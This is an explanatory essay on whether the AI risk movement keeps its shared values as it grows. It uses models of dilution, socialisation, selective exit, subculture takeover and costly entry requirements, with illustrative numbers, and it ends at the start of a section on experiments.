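# How movements concerned with AI risk keep shared values as their membership grows

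## What it means for a growing movement to keep its values

The AI risk movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, campaigners and donors who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Much of it grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. For years the AI risk movement was small, and most academics who had heard of it thought it fringe. Its concerns now have wider support. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which includes a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for help in preparing to slow the technology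 down, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

An old worry is that a movement will lose its values as it grows. Hardly anyone joins a small, slightly embarrassing cause without believing in it, because there is little else to gain. Once the cause has money and famous supporters, people may join for the salary or the connections, and even sincere newcomers may have slightly different values from the founders. The founders' values may change too. Effective altruists were arguing about this by January 2016. In the comments on Wiblin's (2016) *Notice what arguments aren't made (but don't necessarily go and make them)*, one reader feared that wanting to look good to outsiders would leave effective altruism "watered down" until it hardly differed from ordinary charity. Another, who had often heard the argument, thought this extremely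 unlikely and asked for details.

Nobody can supply the details without first deciding whose values are at stake, and which ones.

### The parts of the movement and their stated values

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the oldest part of the movement to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members hoped that technology would remove the limits of human life and wanted it to arrive sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, became a prominent voice there. He later grew worried about whether powerful AI would be safe, wrote several hundred blog posts on how to reason well, and in 2009 founded LessWrong, a forum for people who had liked them. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by a moderator, one of his motives was that better reasoning would help people think about AI. But the values the guide sets out for newcomers concern how to think,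 so a person could hold all of them and still consider AI harmless. They are to change your mind when the argument is good, attach probabilities to your beliefs, and try to find out what is true and not just to win.

Much the same is true of effective altruism, which took shape among Oxford philosophers and at first focused on donations to people in extreme poverty. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* lists four main principles: scope sensitivity (helping more people matters more), impartiality (no extra weight for those who are near or similar to us), a "scout mindset" (looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas) and recognition of tradeoffs. AI is not among them, and when Zach Robinson became the Centre's chief executive in 2024, he wrote that "EA is not AI safety" in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*.

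Funders with ties to effective altruism dominate the field of AI safety, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The best known, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until recently), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Transformer, a news outlet, and Justen's employer both disclose that they take money from Coefficient Giving, which illustrates how hard it is to find a well-informed observer who is wholly independent of the movement.

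The movement also includes people inside the AI companies. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. The July 2026 letter is the broadest expression so far of what company staff want, though its signers include senior executives as well as safety researchers. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they request the "technical and governance tools" with which governments and companies could slow automated AI development together. The letter opens with the hope of "a dramatically better future", and signing it did not mean asking for a slowdown now. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would give up for the cause.

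Some policy groups have a narrower purpose. ControlAI (2026) says its mission is to avert the extinction risks of superintelligence, and by March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to organise American voters, also wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. But its organisers talk to the public about jobs, data centres, scams and child safety as well as catastrophe, and one of their principles is that AI should help people rather than replace them.

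The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI differ more than their names suggest. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members want a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. They can have different reasons for wanting this. The motto on PauseAI's page of values is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", and someone who fears for democracy is as welcome as someone who fears extinction. Members stay out of party politics, reject violence and may use AI (volunteers translate the website with it). Two people who had been involved in PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, says she threw them out for wanting to break the law in protests. Stop AI's organisers also reject violence, but they want a permanent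 ban, call AI safety "an illusion", and want governments to destroy all existing AI-generated text, sound and video.

The newest arrivals came through coalitions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations among its backers, who committed themselves to human control of AI and to protecting family, faith communities, privacy and childhood. The technology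 institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, instead backed the declaration's "spirit" in a separate statement, adding that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable.

Campaigners disagree about whether so broad a coalition is wise. The movement has changed a great deal since it began. The early Extropians wanted, roughly, to alter humanity, and the declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace it.

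Suppose a lorry driver joins in 2026 because self-driving trucks threaten her job. The declaration's backers would consider her one of their own, and PauseAI's organisers would accept her as a full member once she wanted the pause. But she lacks the concern central to ControlAI's mission, and an effective altruist would point out that worry about one's own job is not an impartial motive. LessWrong users would judge her by how she argues. Her arrival lowers the share of people who hold one set of values and raises the share who hold another, so the claim that "the movement is losing its values" can't be assessed until someone specifies which group and which values they mean.

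### How a group's average can change

*Dilution* is a fall in the proportion of members who hold a movement's stated values, caused by who joins. A stated value is an aim or standard of conduct that the movement publicly claims its members share. Suppose 800 of a movement's 1,000 members, or 80%, hold one such value. If 1,000 more people join and only half of them hold it, the proportion drops to 65% (1,300 of 2,000), even though nobody has changed their mind.

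Newcomers do not stay new. *Socialisation* is the process by which they learn and adopt a group's values after joining. If it wins over 40% of the 500 joiners who lacked the value, that makes 200 more holders, and the share recovers to 75%. In general, if *N* members with share *p* admit *M* joiners with share *q*, and socialisation wins over a fraction *s* of the joiners who lack the value, the new share is

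(*Np* + *M*[*q* + *s*(1 − *q*)]) / (*N* + *M*).

In this example, *s* would have to be 60% to get back to 80%. The result is sensitive to who joins. If only 30% of joiners hold the value and there is no socialisation, the holders become a minority once more than 1,500 people have joined.

A survey could find the same 65% for different reasons. Existing members may have changed their values (*value drift*), or the average may have changed because of who left (*selective exit*).

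| What happens to the 1,000 members | Members afterwards | Holders of the value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Dilution: 1,000 join, half of them holders | 2,000 | 1,300 | 65% |
| Dilution, then socialisation of 40% of the joiners who lacked the value | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Value drift: 150 holders change their minds | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| Selective exit: 430 holders leave | 570 | 370 | 65% |
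| Leaders or funders change direction | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The number of holders matters as much as their share of the membership. After dilution, the movement has 500 more holders than it started with, whereas after selective exit it has lost more than half of them. If the movement depends on work done by committed people, dilution may well leave it better off. The share matters more if members vote, or if newcomers learn what behaviour is normal from the people around them. Dilution can also make a movement more militant, for example when people join who lack the founders' commitment to non-violence.

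The change in the last row of the table is easy to miss because a survey of members would not detect it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In 2016 the funder made risks from advanced AI an official focus, and by Justen's count it has since moved more than $530 million to the cause. That could happen without any ordinary effective altruist changing their mind. A new leader may or may not have the same effect. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, became director of Humans in Control in August 2026, and according to the group's announcement, its mission and core strategy are unchanged. The group's demands and spending over the next few years will be better evidence than the announcement.

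*Opportunistic joiners*, who join mainly for money, status or influence rather than for the cause, complicate all of these counts. The lorry driver is not one, because she sincerely wants something, though it differs slightly from what the founders wanted. An opportunist may not share the founders' aims at all and still give the expected answers on a survey, so the measured share of members who hold the founders' values can stay at 80% while the true share falls. Applicant numbers do not help much in detecting this. Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's, according to Transformer. Opportunists are likely to apply to such a prestigious and selective programme, but applications would also rise if many more people had become frightened of AI.

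### Reasoned change and hardening

A movement that promises to follow the evidence can't count every departure from 80% as a loss, as we have so far. Sometimes members drop a belief because they have met a better argument, and they are right to do so.

In about 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that the foundation of his ethics was reaching the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own, "as fast as possible". Today he wants AI development stopped. Anyone who had set out in 1998 to preserve the founder's values would have had to oppose nearly everything the AI risk movement has done since. Effective altruists went through something similar when, over a decade or so, their leading thinkers came to rank AI above global poverty as the most pressing problem. A donor who had joined to pay for malaria nets could reasonably feel that the movement had strayed from its purpose. The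 Centre for Effective Altruism can answer that it promotes "principles over conclusions" because its best guess about what helps most may change. This answer is a bit too convenient, because principles such as impartiality and truth-seeking are so general that almost any change of conclusion, including a self-serving one, can pass as an application of them.

The opposite danger is that a group stops questioning its own beliefs. *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, which announced an earlier list of principles in 2017, warned that an agreed set of values might cause effective altruism to "ossify or become unduly narrow". Transformer describes AI safety researchers who live, work and socialise in a few neighbourhoods, get their money from the same few donors, and may mistake groupthink for truth. Stop AI's organisers go further by proposing a federal AI agency whose members must already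 believe that controlling advanced AI is impossible, so an official who came to doubt this would no longer qualify.

A hardened group does very well if measured only by the share of members who hold the value. If the 200 members in the example who lack it give up and leave, that share rises from 80% to 100%, and nobody is left to argue.

Repeating a survey with whoever answers it measures only the share of respondents who hold a value, so it can't explain why that share changed. Asking people when they joined is an easy improvement, because under dilution newcomers differ from veterans while the veterans' views stay the same. But the veterans who answer are the ones who stayed, so their steady views may hide the departure of many others. To separate value drift from selective exit, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time and keep surveying them after they leave, which is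 expensive and rarely done. To detect a change of direction at the top, researchers should compare members' opinions with the record of budgets, hires and public demands.

Telling reasoned change from ordinary drift is even harder, because the number of members who changed their minds can be the same in both cases. It helps if they gave their reasons at the time, in a form that critics could check, and if people who stood to lose by the new view adopted it too. Open Philanthropy's turn to AI does fairly well on this test. Karnofsky's earlier doubts were on the record, and the turn came five years before Anthropic existed, so no stake in that company can explain it. Later judgements are harder to assess. Dustin Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Many in their circle argue that a cautious company at the frontier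 makes everyone safer, while many in Yudkowsky's think Anthropic hypocritical. The argument for the cautious company might be right, but it also suits an investor's interests, and an outsider can't tell from the position alone whether someone holds it because of the reasoning or because of those interests.

The useful evidence about whether a movement's values have hardened is how it handles dissent. This includes whether members can name something that would change their minds, whether critics inside the group ever win an argument, and whether those critics are still in the group a few years later.

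## Theories of how growth changes a group

People who worry that growth will harm a movement usually have a particular cause in mind. Some blame the newcomers, and others think the message gets distorted before it reaches them. A third view is that newcomers hardly matter and the damage depends on which members leave. Economists and sociologists have built mathematical models of several of these processes, though mostly to explain churches and companies.

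### Creators, casual fans and exploiters

*Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (Chapman, 2015) gives the most elaborate of the stories, which is about music scenes and other subcultures. A few creators invent something new and share it with each other for fun. Fanatics gather around them and do the unpaid work, such as putting on events and dealing with accountants. Chapman calls both groups "geeks". If outsiders can enjoy the new thing without mastering its details, "mops" (short for "members of the public") turn up. They want a good time and contribute as little as they reasonably can.

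The geeks are pleased at first, because an audience is flattering and ticket money lets some creators quit their day jobs. But as the mops multiply, the fanatics end up working for people they have little in common with. Mops also prefer the songs that sound most like everything else, so some creators start writing milder ones. At this point the fanatics may all quit, and then the subculture collapses.

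If the subculture survives, it attracts "sociopaths", Chapman's term for exploiters rather than a clinical diagnosis. They befriend the creators and copy how they dress and talk, with more polish. The "mops" (members of the public) can't tell the difference and start treating the exploiters as the leaders. Admission prices go up tenfold, a few fanatics get jobs as staff, and the rest leave in disgust. After a couple of years, the novelty has worn off and the exploiters move on.

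In the terms of the previous section, the mops cause dilution and the sociopaths are opportunistic joiners. The sociopaths come after the mops because they need a crowd to exploit, so Chapman thinks a subculture can keep them out by limiting the number of mops. He suggests that about six mops per geek is ideal and that more than ten is unworkable, but he has no data for either number. He does not recommend keeping everyone out, because barriers to entry make a subculture comfortable but also keep it small. He concludes, unhappily, that geeks need some sociopaths if their invention is to become more than a hobby, and he advises geeks to learn a few of the sociopaths' tricks.

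Chapman's account depends on casual followers, or "mops", remaining casual. Chapman concedes in a footnote that anyone may change roles. This concession is significant because if enough mops become fanatics, the ratio of mops to fanatics never gets too high.

Chapman's theory also depends on there being exploiters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures*, calls Chapman's essay a classic but says he has seen few such takeovers. Instead, he has seen good people gradually stop cooperating and then turn on each other, each convinced that they alone embody the movement's true spirit. In his version, a growing movement has enough new status for everyone, and the fighting starts when growth slows and ambitious people can rise only by taking status from each other. A commenter on *On Geeks, MOPs, and Sociopaths*, a LessWrong dialogue about Chapman's essay, argued that a takeover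 does harm by pushing out the people who made the valuable thing, even if those who replace them are perfectly nice. A heavy metal scene taken over this way, for example, would have many friendships but little heavy metal.

This version of the theory seems to fit a movement like AI safety better, because a well-meaning professional manager could displace an awkward researcher there without exploiting anybody. It also avoids an obvious abuse of Chapman's terms, in which a founder who resents a talented newcomer calls them a sociopath.

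Subcultures are a poor guide to how casual supporters affect campaigns. A mop (a casual fan) at a concert takes up the organisers' time and gives little back. Someone who signs a petition and never thinks about it again requires almost nothing of a campaign's organisers, and politicians may count the signature.

### Messages that change in the telling

Newcomers might also lack the founders' values because nobody explained those values to them properly. *Fidelity* is how much of an idea's original content survives when someone passes it on. Kerry Vaughan used the term in a model explaining why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become wary of spreading its ideas through mass media.

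Vaughan's model starts from the children's game of telephone, in which a message becomes unrecognisable as players whisper it from one to the next. Some ways of passing on a message lose more than others. As an illustration, if each retelling preserves 90% of the content, 59% is left after five retellings, but if each preserves 60%, only 8% is left. Vaughan judged a way of communicating by how many ideas it can cover, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback the listener can give, and whether people change their minds in that setting. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter does badly on all of them.

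Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The philosopher William MacAskill had written a 15-page journal article on it, covering questions such as who would take the job otherwise. Newspapers turned this into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." A reader who joined because of the headline would arrive with an altered version of effective altruism and pass it on to friends.

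The second step in the argument is that the damage would be permanent. Owen Cotton-Barratt had proposed that a movement's growth depends on how much people know about its ideas and how favourably they feel towards them. Publicity for a crude version of the ideas may win some recruits now, but put off others who would have liked the ideas themselves and won't look at them again. Vaughan assumed here that many people would like the ideas if they understood them. He was unsure whether dilution was a serious worry, and claimed only that careless communication would make it worse.

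The best reply comes from a campaigner who has trained more than 500 activists in using social media. The campaigner accepted most of Vaughan's model, including much of his caution about newspapers, but argued that the movement's organisations should be on social media anyway, because people there will discuss effective altruism with or without them. If the organisations stay away, strangers will learn a crude version of it, an "almost you", from opponents or half-informed supporters. On this view, a short post does its job if it sends some readers to a book or a conversation, even if it doesn't explain the whole idea.

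The model also assumes that a newcomer has to understand a good deal. That is true of someone who will choose research projects or give away money, but much less true of a voter whom ControlAI or PauseAI wants to back a halt to superintelligence, because a demand that short can be repeated many times without changing. The reasoning behind it gets lost, though, and a supporter who never heard it may not notice when a politician offers a similar-sounding law that does much less.

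### When the doubters leave

Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) tries to explain why cults often seem to become more fanatical after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about the founder. Psychologists usually explained this by cognitive dissonance. People who have given away their property in expectation of flying saucers can't bear to admit that they were wrong, so they find new reasons to believe. Yudkowsky proposed that the group could become more extreme even if none of its members did. When the saucers fail to arrive, the first person to leave is probably one of the more sceptical members, who used to restrain the others.

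The name "evaporative cooling" comes from physics. When the fastest atoms in a trap escape, the average energy of the gas falls and it gets colder.

Suppose 100 members rate their certainty from 0 to 10. 40 are at 4, 40 are at 6, and 20 are at 9, so the average is 5.8. If 30 of the people at 4 leave, the average among the other 70 rises to 6.6, though nobody has changed their mind. This is selective exit, but Yudkowsky thought value drift would follow. The remaining members now hear arguments mostly from one side, and the people at 6, who used to be in the middle, become the doubters. If they and the ten people still at 4 also leave, only the 20 at 9 remain.

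Yudkowsky gave two examples from groups closer to home. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became known, many of her followers left with Branden, and the institute that bears Rand's name was reportedly more fanatical afterwards. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted every libertarian until most of them left or fell silent, and the list moved well to the left. (The mechanism may be older than the essay. According to a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, the political theorist Russell Hardin had already proposed it under another name.)

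Later research has cast doubt on the most famous case in Yudkowsky's essay, the flying saucer story from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists who had infiltrated a small group around a woman named Dorothy Martin. They reported that the believers kept their beliefs and began to recruit after the prophecy failed. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, concluded from archives that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on LessWrong, recounts that one of the psychologists interfered with the group by posing as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax of the study. A 2011 *Slate* article, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, reviewed later studies of failed prophecies and found no group that responded by zealously seeking new members. Most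 had only adjusted their beliefs a little.

The arithmetic still holds as long as doubters leave first. But Yudkowsky and the dissonance theorists were both explaining why groups come back stronger after a shock, and it now looks as if groups often don't.

Who leaves a group depends on who has become uncomfortable in it, so doubters don't always leave first. After a failed prophecy, the sceptics leave. In a movement that is filling up with moderate newcomers, the most committed veterans may well leave first, and their exit makes the movement milder, adding to the dilution. PauseAI US also lost its radicals, and presumably became more moderate, when Holly Elmore threw out the people who wanted to break the law in protests.

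Yudkowsky advised waiting until well after expulsion seems justified before expelling anyone, partly because one loud dissenter makes milder dissenters look reasonable. But he thought a technical mailing list has to exclude even friendly people who don't know the subject, or no work gets done. He also admitted that his theory of moderation might not have served him very well in practice.

### Growth against socialisation

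None of the stories includes a growth rate above which any of this matters. The following illustrative model, made for this text with invented numbers, extends the previous section's one-off calculation to a movement that grows every year.

Let *p* be the share of members who hold some stated value. Each year membership grows by a fraction *g*, and a share *j* of the joiners hold the value. The share in the enlarged movement is then

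*p*₁ = (*p* + *gj*) / (1 + *g*).

During the year, socialisation wins over a share *c* of the members who lack the value, and a share *d* of the holders lapse. So the movement ends the year with

*p*′ = (1 − *d*)*p*₁ + *c*(1 − *p*₁).

If the rates stay the same for long enough, *p* stops changing. Setting *p*′ equal to *p* and solving gives the long-run share:

*p* = [(1 − *c* − *d*)*gj* + *c*(1 + *g*)] / (*g* + *c* + *d*).

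In a hypothetical movement, half of new members hold a shared value. Each year, socialisation leads 20% of members without the value to adopt it, while 5% of those who hold it abandon it. The long-run share of members who hold the value is 80% with no growth, 74% with 10% annual growth and 62% if membership doubles every year. That share would not fall below 57.5% however fast the movement grew, because each cohort goes through at least one round of socialisation before the next arrives.

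Growth lowers the share of members who hold the movement's values only if the share among joiners is below the level the movement would reach without them, which is *c*/(*c* + *d*), or 80% in this example. A movement that doesn't teach its values at all (*c* = 0) keeps a higher share by growing. Without growth, its share falls to zero as members slowly lose the values, but if it doubles yearly, recruits keep the share at 45%.

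The change comes quickly when growth is fast. A movement that starts at 80% and begins doubling each year falls to 69% after one year and 65% after two. If growth then stops, recovery is slower, and the movement needs about two and a half years to regain half of what it lost.

A weak point of the model is that *c* is constant. Newcomers learn a group's values largely from the people they meet, so they should learn them less often as people who hold those values become scarce. Economists who study how cultural traits spread include this effect in their models. In the model that Bisin and Verdier (2023) set out, parents with trait *a* pass it on directly with probability τᵃ, and parents with the rival trait *b* pass theirs on with probability τᵇ. If the parents fail, their child copies a random member of the population, in which a share *q* have trait *a*. The chance that a child from a *b*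 family ends up with trait *a* is therefore (1 − τᵇ)*q*. If τᵇ is 0.1, this chance is 72% when four-fifths of the population have trait *a*, but only 18% when one-fifth do.

Over time the share changes at the rate

*dq*/*dt* = *q*(1 − *q*)(τᵃ − τᵇ).

Trait *a* spreads only if its holders are better than their rivals at teaching it directly. Being there first gives it no advantage. If success rates are fixed, the trait either takes over or dies out. But families differ from campaign groups, and members who see their values becoming rare might start putting more effort into teaching them.

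Adding some of this to the growth model makes a large difference. Suppose the share of non-holders won over each year equals a quarter of the share of members who hold the value, instead of a fixed 20%. With no growth, the long-run share of holders is still 80%.

| Long-run share of holders | No growth | 10% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example: half of joiners hold the value | 80% | 74% | 62% |
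| Socialisation wins over 40% a year, not 20% | 89% | 85% | 74% |
| Only 30% of joiners hold the value | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| Half of joiners hold it; socialisation depends on contact with holders | 80% | 71% | 57% |
| Only 10% of joiners hold it; fixed socialisation | 80% | 65% | 38% |
| Only 10% of joiners hold it; socialisation depends on contact with holders | 80% | 52% | 14% |

Whether socialisation depends on contact makes little difference when many newcomers already hold the value. When only a tenth of them do and membership doubles yearly, it determines whether the people who hold the value end up as a large minority or a very small one. A movement's success in absorbing several cohorts of sympathetic newcomers therefore doesn't show that it could absorb a less sympathetic cohort.

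Nothing in the model explains why the joiners are good or bad. For that one needs a theory of who wants to join.

### The price of getting in

Many religious groups demand things of their members that seem pointless, like wearing odd clothes or giving up coffee. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the early 1990s that these demands are a large part of why strict churches are strong. *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride, 2014) summarizes the argument clearly. The congregation together produces much of what a church offers, such as fervent services and help from other members. This tempts people to free-ride, enjoying these benefits while contributing little. If many do, the services become lifeless and there is less to enjoy. Church leaders can't see how devout anyone is, but they can see whether someone drinks. A ban on alcohol is a much smaller loss to someone who already spends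 most evenings at church than to someone who wants company at church on Sunday and at the pub on Saturday.

If membership in a group is worth 10 to a committed person and 4 to an opportunist, and joining requires a sacrifice of 6, the committed person gains 4 by joining and the opportunist would lose 2, so only the committed person joins. The requirement can make committed members better off even if the sacrifice itself produces nothing. If, without it, opportunists made up half the group and reduced the value of membership to committed people from 10 to 3, committed people would prefer to make the sacrifice and keep a net value of 4.

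If the group then acquires perks worth 5 to everyone, such as salaries, travel or famous friends, membership becomes worth 9 to the opportunist, who now joins even though the entry cost is still 6. The committed now value membership at 15, so the leaders could raise the cost to 10, which would keep opportunists out again while the committed still joined. In general, an entry cost separates the two types if it is higher than an opportunist's total gain from joining and lower than a committed person's.

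Sometimes no burden on members can deter opportunists without also driving away the committed. If the perks were worth 12 to opportunists and 5 to the committed, opportunists would value membership at 16 and the committed at 15. Any burden heavy enough to deter the opportunists would drive the committed away first. This could happen in a movement that offers status, which may matter most to people who care least about the cause.

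The demands a group makes of members also have to deter insincere people more than sincere ones. Carvalho's *Religious Clubs* describes how unconventional dress, speech and diet stigmatise members in the wider society, and stigma is hard to escape with money. Six months of unpaid work, by contrast, keeps out a sincere person with no savings and lets in an opportunist with rich parents. Once a cause is respectable, as the AI risk movement's is becoming, it loses the stigma that used to screen out insincere people without any effort by the group.

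The evidence from churches fits Iannaccone's account fairly well. McBride reports American survey data from 1987 to 1989 in which members of stricter denominations gave an average of $839 a year, or 3.4% of their income, while members of less strict denominations gave $473, or 2.2%. Contributions were also more even in the stricter group, so a few generous donors do not explain the gap. But some of the samples are very small, and the pattern has exceptions. The 29 Jehovah's Witnesses gave an average of $304, less than half of what the Presbyterians gave, perhaps because Witnesses contribute their time. This kind of comparison also cannot show whether strict rules make members committed or committed members choose strict rules, so laboratory tests of entry costs and the records of communes are useful too.

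McBride's own objection is that successful strict churches have many free-riders and seem to want them. About 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door, and roughly as many people attend meetings without doing so. In the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members give up alcohol, tobacco, coffee and tea, local leaders arrange for people they know contribute little to be visited at home and befriended. If strictness were meant to get rid of free-riders, this outreach would defeat its purpose.

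McBride argues that committed members "are not born but must be produced". People learn to value a religion by taking part in it, so a church lets them take part before they contribute, in the hope that they will contribute later, though some never will. On this view, demanding entry requirements are meant to discourage people who would probably *remain* free-riders, and a church that kept out everyone who was not yet committed would eventually run out of members. The exceptions are groups such as the Amish and Hasidic Jews, who can shut out nearly all outsiders because they have many children and raise them in the faith.

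A movement to prevent an AI catastrophe can't wait for its members' children to grow up, so it has to recruit adults. Most of them will be lukewarm when they arrive, and entry requirements strict enough to stop opportunists will also stop some people who would have come to share the movement's values through socialisation. In the basic example of the growth model, where half the joiners lack the value and 20% of those adopt it each year, about half of the lukewarm would hold the value after three years if none lapsed. How many of them a movement should turn away to exclude one opportunist depends on how much harm an opportunist can do, which is surely more for someone who controls a budget than for someone who attends a protest.

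### Recruitment, socialisation and departure together

In "Keeping the Faith" (1991), the organisation theorists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll put all three processes into one computer simulation of a firm. Each simulated employee *i* has a score *C*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for how fully they have taken on the culture that management wants. With its functions simplified, the model has three rules.

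The firm hires enough people to replace those who leave and to grow at a chosen rate. Recruits' scores vary around an average, which is higher if the firm is selective.

*Socialisation.* Each period an employee's score moves part of the way towards a target:

change in *C*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ[*w* + (1 − *w*)*C̄* − *C*ᵢ].

Here *C̄* is the average score of the other employees, and *w* is the weight of management, which pulls everyone towards a score of 1. The employee's openness to influence, *s*ᵢ, starts high and falls with time in the job.

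*Departure.* The chance that an employee leaves is

*e*ᵢ = *e*₀ + *a*(1 − *C*ᵢ),

where *e*₀ covers ordinary reasons like retirement, and *a* measures how strongly a poor fit makes people quit.

Harrison and Carroll ran the simulation for several types of organisation, from bureaucracies to start-ups. The cultures were robust and usually settled at a stable level. Fast growth and high turnover, which most people expect to weaken a culture, could help to stabilise it.

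Turnover strengthens a group's culture whenever recruits are more likely to hold the shared value than the people they replace. For example, a group might have 1,000 members, 800 of whom hold a value, and in one year lose 90 members and gain 90 recruits, half of whom hold it. If all members are equally likely to leave, 72 of those who leave hold the value, and the share of members who hold it falls from 80% to 77.3%. If members who lack the value are five times as likely to leave (25% of them, against 5% of those who hold it), only 40 of those who leave hold it, and the share rises to 80.5%.

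Growth can help because new people are easier to influence. With a target of 0.9, a newcomer who starts at 0.5 and has an openness of 0.4 reaches 0.66 in one period. A veteran with the same score and an openness of 0.05 reaches only 0.52. An organisation full of doubters who rarely change their minds may therefore find it easier to build the culture it wants by recruiting new people than by converting existing members. But a large intake also lowers *C̄*, the average score of colleagues, and with it the target. If management has half the weight, a drop in *C̄* from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the target from 0.9 to 0.8. Growth is therefore safest where leaders deal with newcomers directly and don't leave them to learn from one another.

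In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll later extended the model to terrorist organisations, top management teams, firms in decline and mergers, among other things. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), they thought a merger should be judged by growth rates, selectivity, socialisation and turnover as well as by whether the two cultures look alike. A merger may be a better comparison for a movement that joins a broad coalition, because people arrive in blocks with their own leaders and habits.

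In Harrison and Carroll's model, socialisation pulls people towards 1, the culture management wants. This is hard to apply to a movement because it assumes that management knows what culture it wants and goes on wanting it. If the leaders drift, strong socialisation spreads their new values faster, and the employees who quit over it are the ones who kept the old values. Movements also have weaker tools than firms, since anyone can call themselves an effective altruist without being hired, and people who drift away seldom say they are leaving.

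High turnover has another drawback, which scores for cultural fit don't measure. In *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, Glance, Hogg and Huberman modelled firms whose trained workers become more productive with experience. They found that a small increase in training could set off explosive growth in output, and that high productivity went with low turnover. A research group that replaces a third of its staff every year might therefore have fully committed members who aren't very good at research.

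The strong culture that Harrison and Carroll measured is close to what Yudkowsky feared. In both accounts, the people who fit least well leave, which raises the average fit of those who remain. Managers may welcome this if the shared value is punctuality, but if it is the belief that a particular plan will prevent catastrophe, the people who left may have been the only ones who would have noticed that the plan was failing.

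### Where the theories disagree

These theories can't all be right about the same movement at the same time, and they differ on points that one could check.

Theories of group growth differ on who leaves after a rush of newcomers. Chapman expects the fanatics to leave, worn out by serving people who don't care. Harrison and Carroll expect those who fit in worst to leave, and in Yudkowsky's account the doubters leave when something shakes the group. If both the fanatics and the doubters left, the movement would lose the people who did most of the work and the people who asked awkward questions, but members' average views could stay the same, so a survey of current members could miss the loss.

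The theories also differ on timing. In the growth model, the share of members who hold the shared values falls while the movement is growing quickly and recovers when growth slows. Alexander expects the reverse, with members getting along during the boom and feuding afterwards. Chapman argues that slower growth comes too late to help, because the creators have gone and nobody is left to teach the newcomers.

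If Vaughan is right, how people joined should matter more than when they joined. Someone who joined through a long conversation in a year of rapid growth should understand the ideas better than someone who joined through a headline in a quiet year. In the growth model, everyone who joins in a given year is alike, and the gap between newcomers and veterans should shrink with time. It should shrink fastest in the first year or so if Harrison and Carroll are right that people are most open to influence when they are new.

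According to Iannaccone, making a group harder to join should increase what the average member contributes. McBride would expect the same at first, but if joining is too hard, he would also expect a shortage of committed members some years later, because lukewarm people who would have become committed never joined. A study that ended after a year or two would miss this shortage and overstate the benefits of strictness.

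Iannaccone and Chapman differ most on what happens when the money runs out. In Iannaccone's framework, opportunists came for the perks, so they should leave first, and the share of members who hold the stated values should rise as the movement shrinks. Chapman also expects the exploiters to leave once there is nothing more to take, but in his account most of the people who cared have already left by then, and the few who remain no longer speak to each other.

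## Experiments on growing groups and on recruitment by pay and status

When a movement doubles its membership in a year, its money, leaders and public reputation usually change too, so it is hard to tell which change caused any loss of shared values. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers decide who joins, when and on what terms. But laboratory groups are small and last an hour or two, and their members rarely care about anything in them except the money. Laboratory experiments can therefore show that a mechanism from the previous section is real, but not how much it matters in a movement. Experiments on hiring for real jobs are more informative about that.

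### Adding people to a group that works well

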